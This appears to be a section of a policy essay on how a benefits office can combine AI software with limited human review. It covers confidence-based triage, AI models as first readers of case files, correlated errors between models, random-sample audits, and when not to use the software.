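Most offices that can't review everything will want to review the riskiest cases. The Australian framework would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. People would review actions with serious or irreversible effects, and actions in which the system has low confidence. The illustrative office already sorts by consequence, since it reviews all refusals. Sorting by confidence is more dangerous because it relies on the software's own score, so reviewers never see the mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

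*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much the number of reviews can depend on technical details. The study used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with those of human coders. It ran the model with eight slightly different setups, for example with and without worked examples in the instructions. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would send 41.0% of answers under one setup and 0.9% under another.

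In an office with 20,000 cases a month, that is the difference between 8,200 reviews and 180. With the setup that produced only 180 reviews, the unreviewed answers were right only 68.7% of the time, almost the same as its answers overall, and about 98% of its disagreements with the human coders would never have reached a reviewer. The office's manager would have almost no backlog and might conclude that the system was working well. The rule worked better with the standard setup, where it sent 36.0% of answers to people. The remaining answers were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers, but about a third of the disagreements would still have gone unreviewed.

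On 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one, so running the same model several times and reviewing only the disputed cases would not have caught these disagreements either. The human coders may have been wrong on some of them. The study also covers only one older model and one task, and its review rule was hypothetical. In the setup that sent only 0.9% to people, the model reasoned before answering, and the procedure may have read the score from the wrong place in its output. But an agency could make the same mistake, and its monthly figures would show only that few cases needed review.

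Suppliers should therefore have to show how much human review their system needs, not just how accurate it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its output and the other 29.6%. With 20,000 cases a month and 15 minutes per review, the first system would need 480 more hours of review each month, or four more reviewers.

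The office can guard against bad sorting by checking a random sample of the cases that the software rates as safe. If reviewers find 30 errors in a sample of 300, the office knows that its sorting has failed and can look for what the errors have in common.

### AI as a first reader

An AI model could also read each file before a person does and point out contradictions, which would cost very little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several AI models judge about 5,000 items against written criteria, such as whether a student's answer contained a required fact. The most expensive of the three language models in their main comparison cost about $20 for the whole set.

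Testers who planted errors in psychology papers found that current models catch simple mistakes immediately. Such models look promising for Brazil, where comparing each form with the attached documents could probably have flagged many of the contradictions behind automatic refusals. They would help much less in South Africa, where an appellant can't submit the receipt that would prove her case.

Complicated files are harder. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) studied a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models helped trace themes through a family's case, but they couldn't reliably pick out which notes mattered for the agency's goals, especially as cases became more complex. Models can also be weak on local law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law without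 letting them look anything up. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited in written answers were correct. Administrative law was among the weakest areas. A benefits office should get better results, because newer models have since come out and it would give its model the text of the law.

The more lasting problem is that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. When models in the Colombian test got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for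 human forecasters. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested almost exactly the arrangement that an office might want, with a cheap model judging first and passing uncertain cases to a stronger one. When the first model was confidently wrong, the others repeated its answer more than 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. Passing uncertain cases on improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. (Some of the "errors" may reflect unwritten habits of the human raters, which no model could have known.)

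Suppose the software wrongly refuses 400 of 4,000 people. An AI reader that caught 80% of these errors would leave 80 undetected. If it instead repeated the software's mistake in 85% of the 400 cases, it would leave 340, and the office's records would show that two systems had reached the same decision. An AI reader is therefore most useful when it works from evidence the software did not use. If the payroll register is wrong, a model has a good chance of catching the error from the dismissal letter, but almost none from the same payroll entry alone.

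*Flow-by-Flow* objects that if an AI verifies another AI, somebody must verify the verifier, so the work ends up with human reviewers anyway. Sampling answers much of this objection. Suppose the AI reader flags 1,000 of the 4,000 refusals as doubtful and clears the rest. People then review the 1,000 and a random 300 of the cleared cases, which takes 19,500 minutes instead of the 60,000 needed to review them all. If careful reviewers find no wrong refusals among the 300, there are probably fewer than 30 among the 3,000 cleared. If 5% of the 300 are wrong, about 150 people a month are wrongly losing their benefit without a human having looked at their case, and the office should go back to reviewing every refusal.

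Sampling has to continue while the AI reader is in use, because a new version of the model or a new application form can suddenly change the errors it makes. Reviewing a sample also can't satisfy a law that entitles every refused applicant to a human review.

### Not using the system

If an office can't staff any of these arrangements, it can decide not to use the software. Relins and Birks recommend that British police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence, and that they prefer simpler tools that do the job. Yorke notes that the EU's AI Act already requires agencies to suspend use of a high-risk system under certain risk conditions. Somebody still has to monitor the system to notice those conditions.

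The strongest objection is that officials without software also keep people waiting and make mistakes, as the audits in Brazil and Telangana showed. *Flow-by-Flow* replies that an AI with a lower error rate can still do more harm if it handles many more cases. That argument is persuasive for patents, where AI also multiplies the applications, but less so for child grants, because the number of children doesn't depend on the software.

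For new claims, the delays from deciding every case by hand would probably do far more harm than wrongly refusing 400 people. If the illustrative office received 20,000 claims a month and spent 15 minutes on each, its 12 reviewers could finish 5,760. The queue would grow by 14,240 people a month, most of them entitled to the money.

The office could avoid both by letting the software approve claims but not refuse them. The software would approve the clear cases at once, and an official would decide the remaining 4,000. The software's mistakes would then cost the state money without leaving anybody hungry, and the office could estimate the loss from its monthly sample of 300 approvals. This works only if people can't easily learn what to write on the form to get an automatic approval.

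The objection about delay is much weaker when the software checks people who already receive a benefit. If Telangana had never run its matching program on existing ration cards, nobody would have waited longer for rice. The state would have kept subsidising some families who owned cars, and that cost has to be weighed against the families who would have kept their cards. A state with few reviewers could therefore reasonably let software approve new claims but not cancel existing ones until an official has visited the family.
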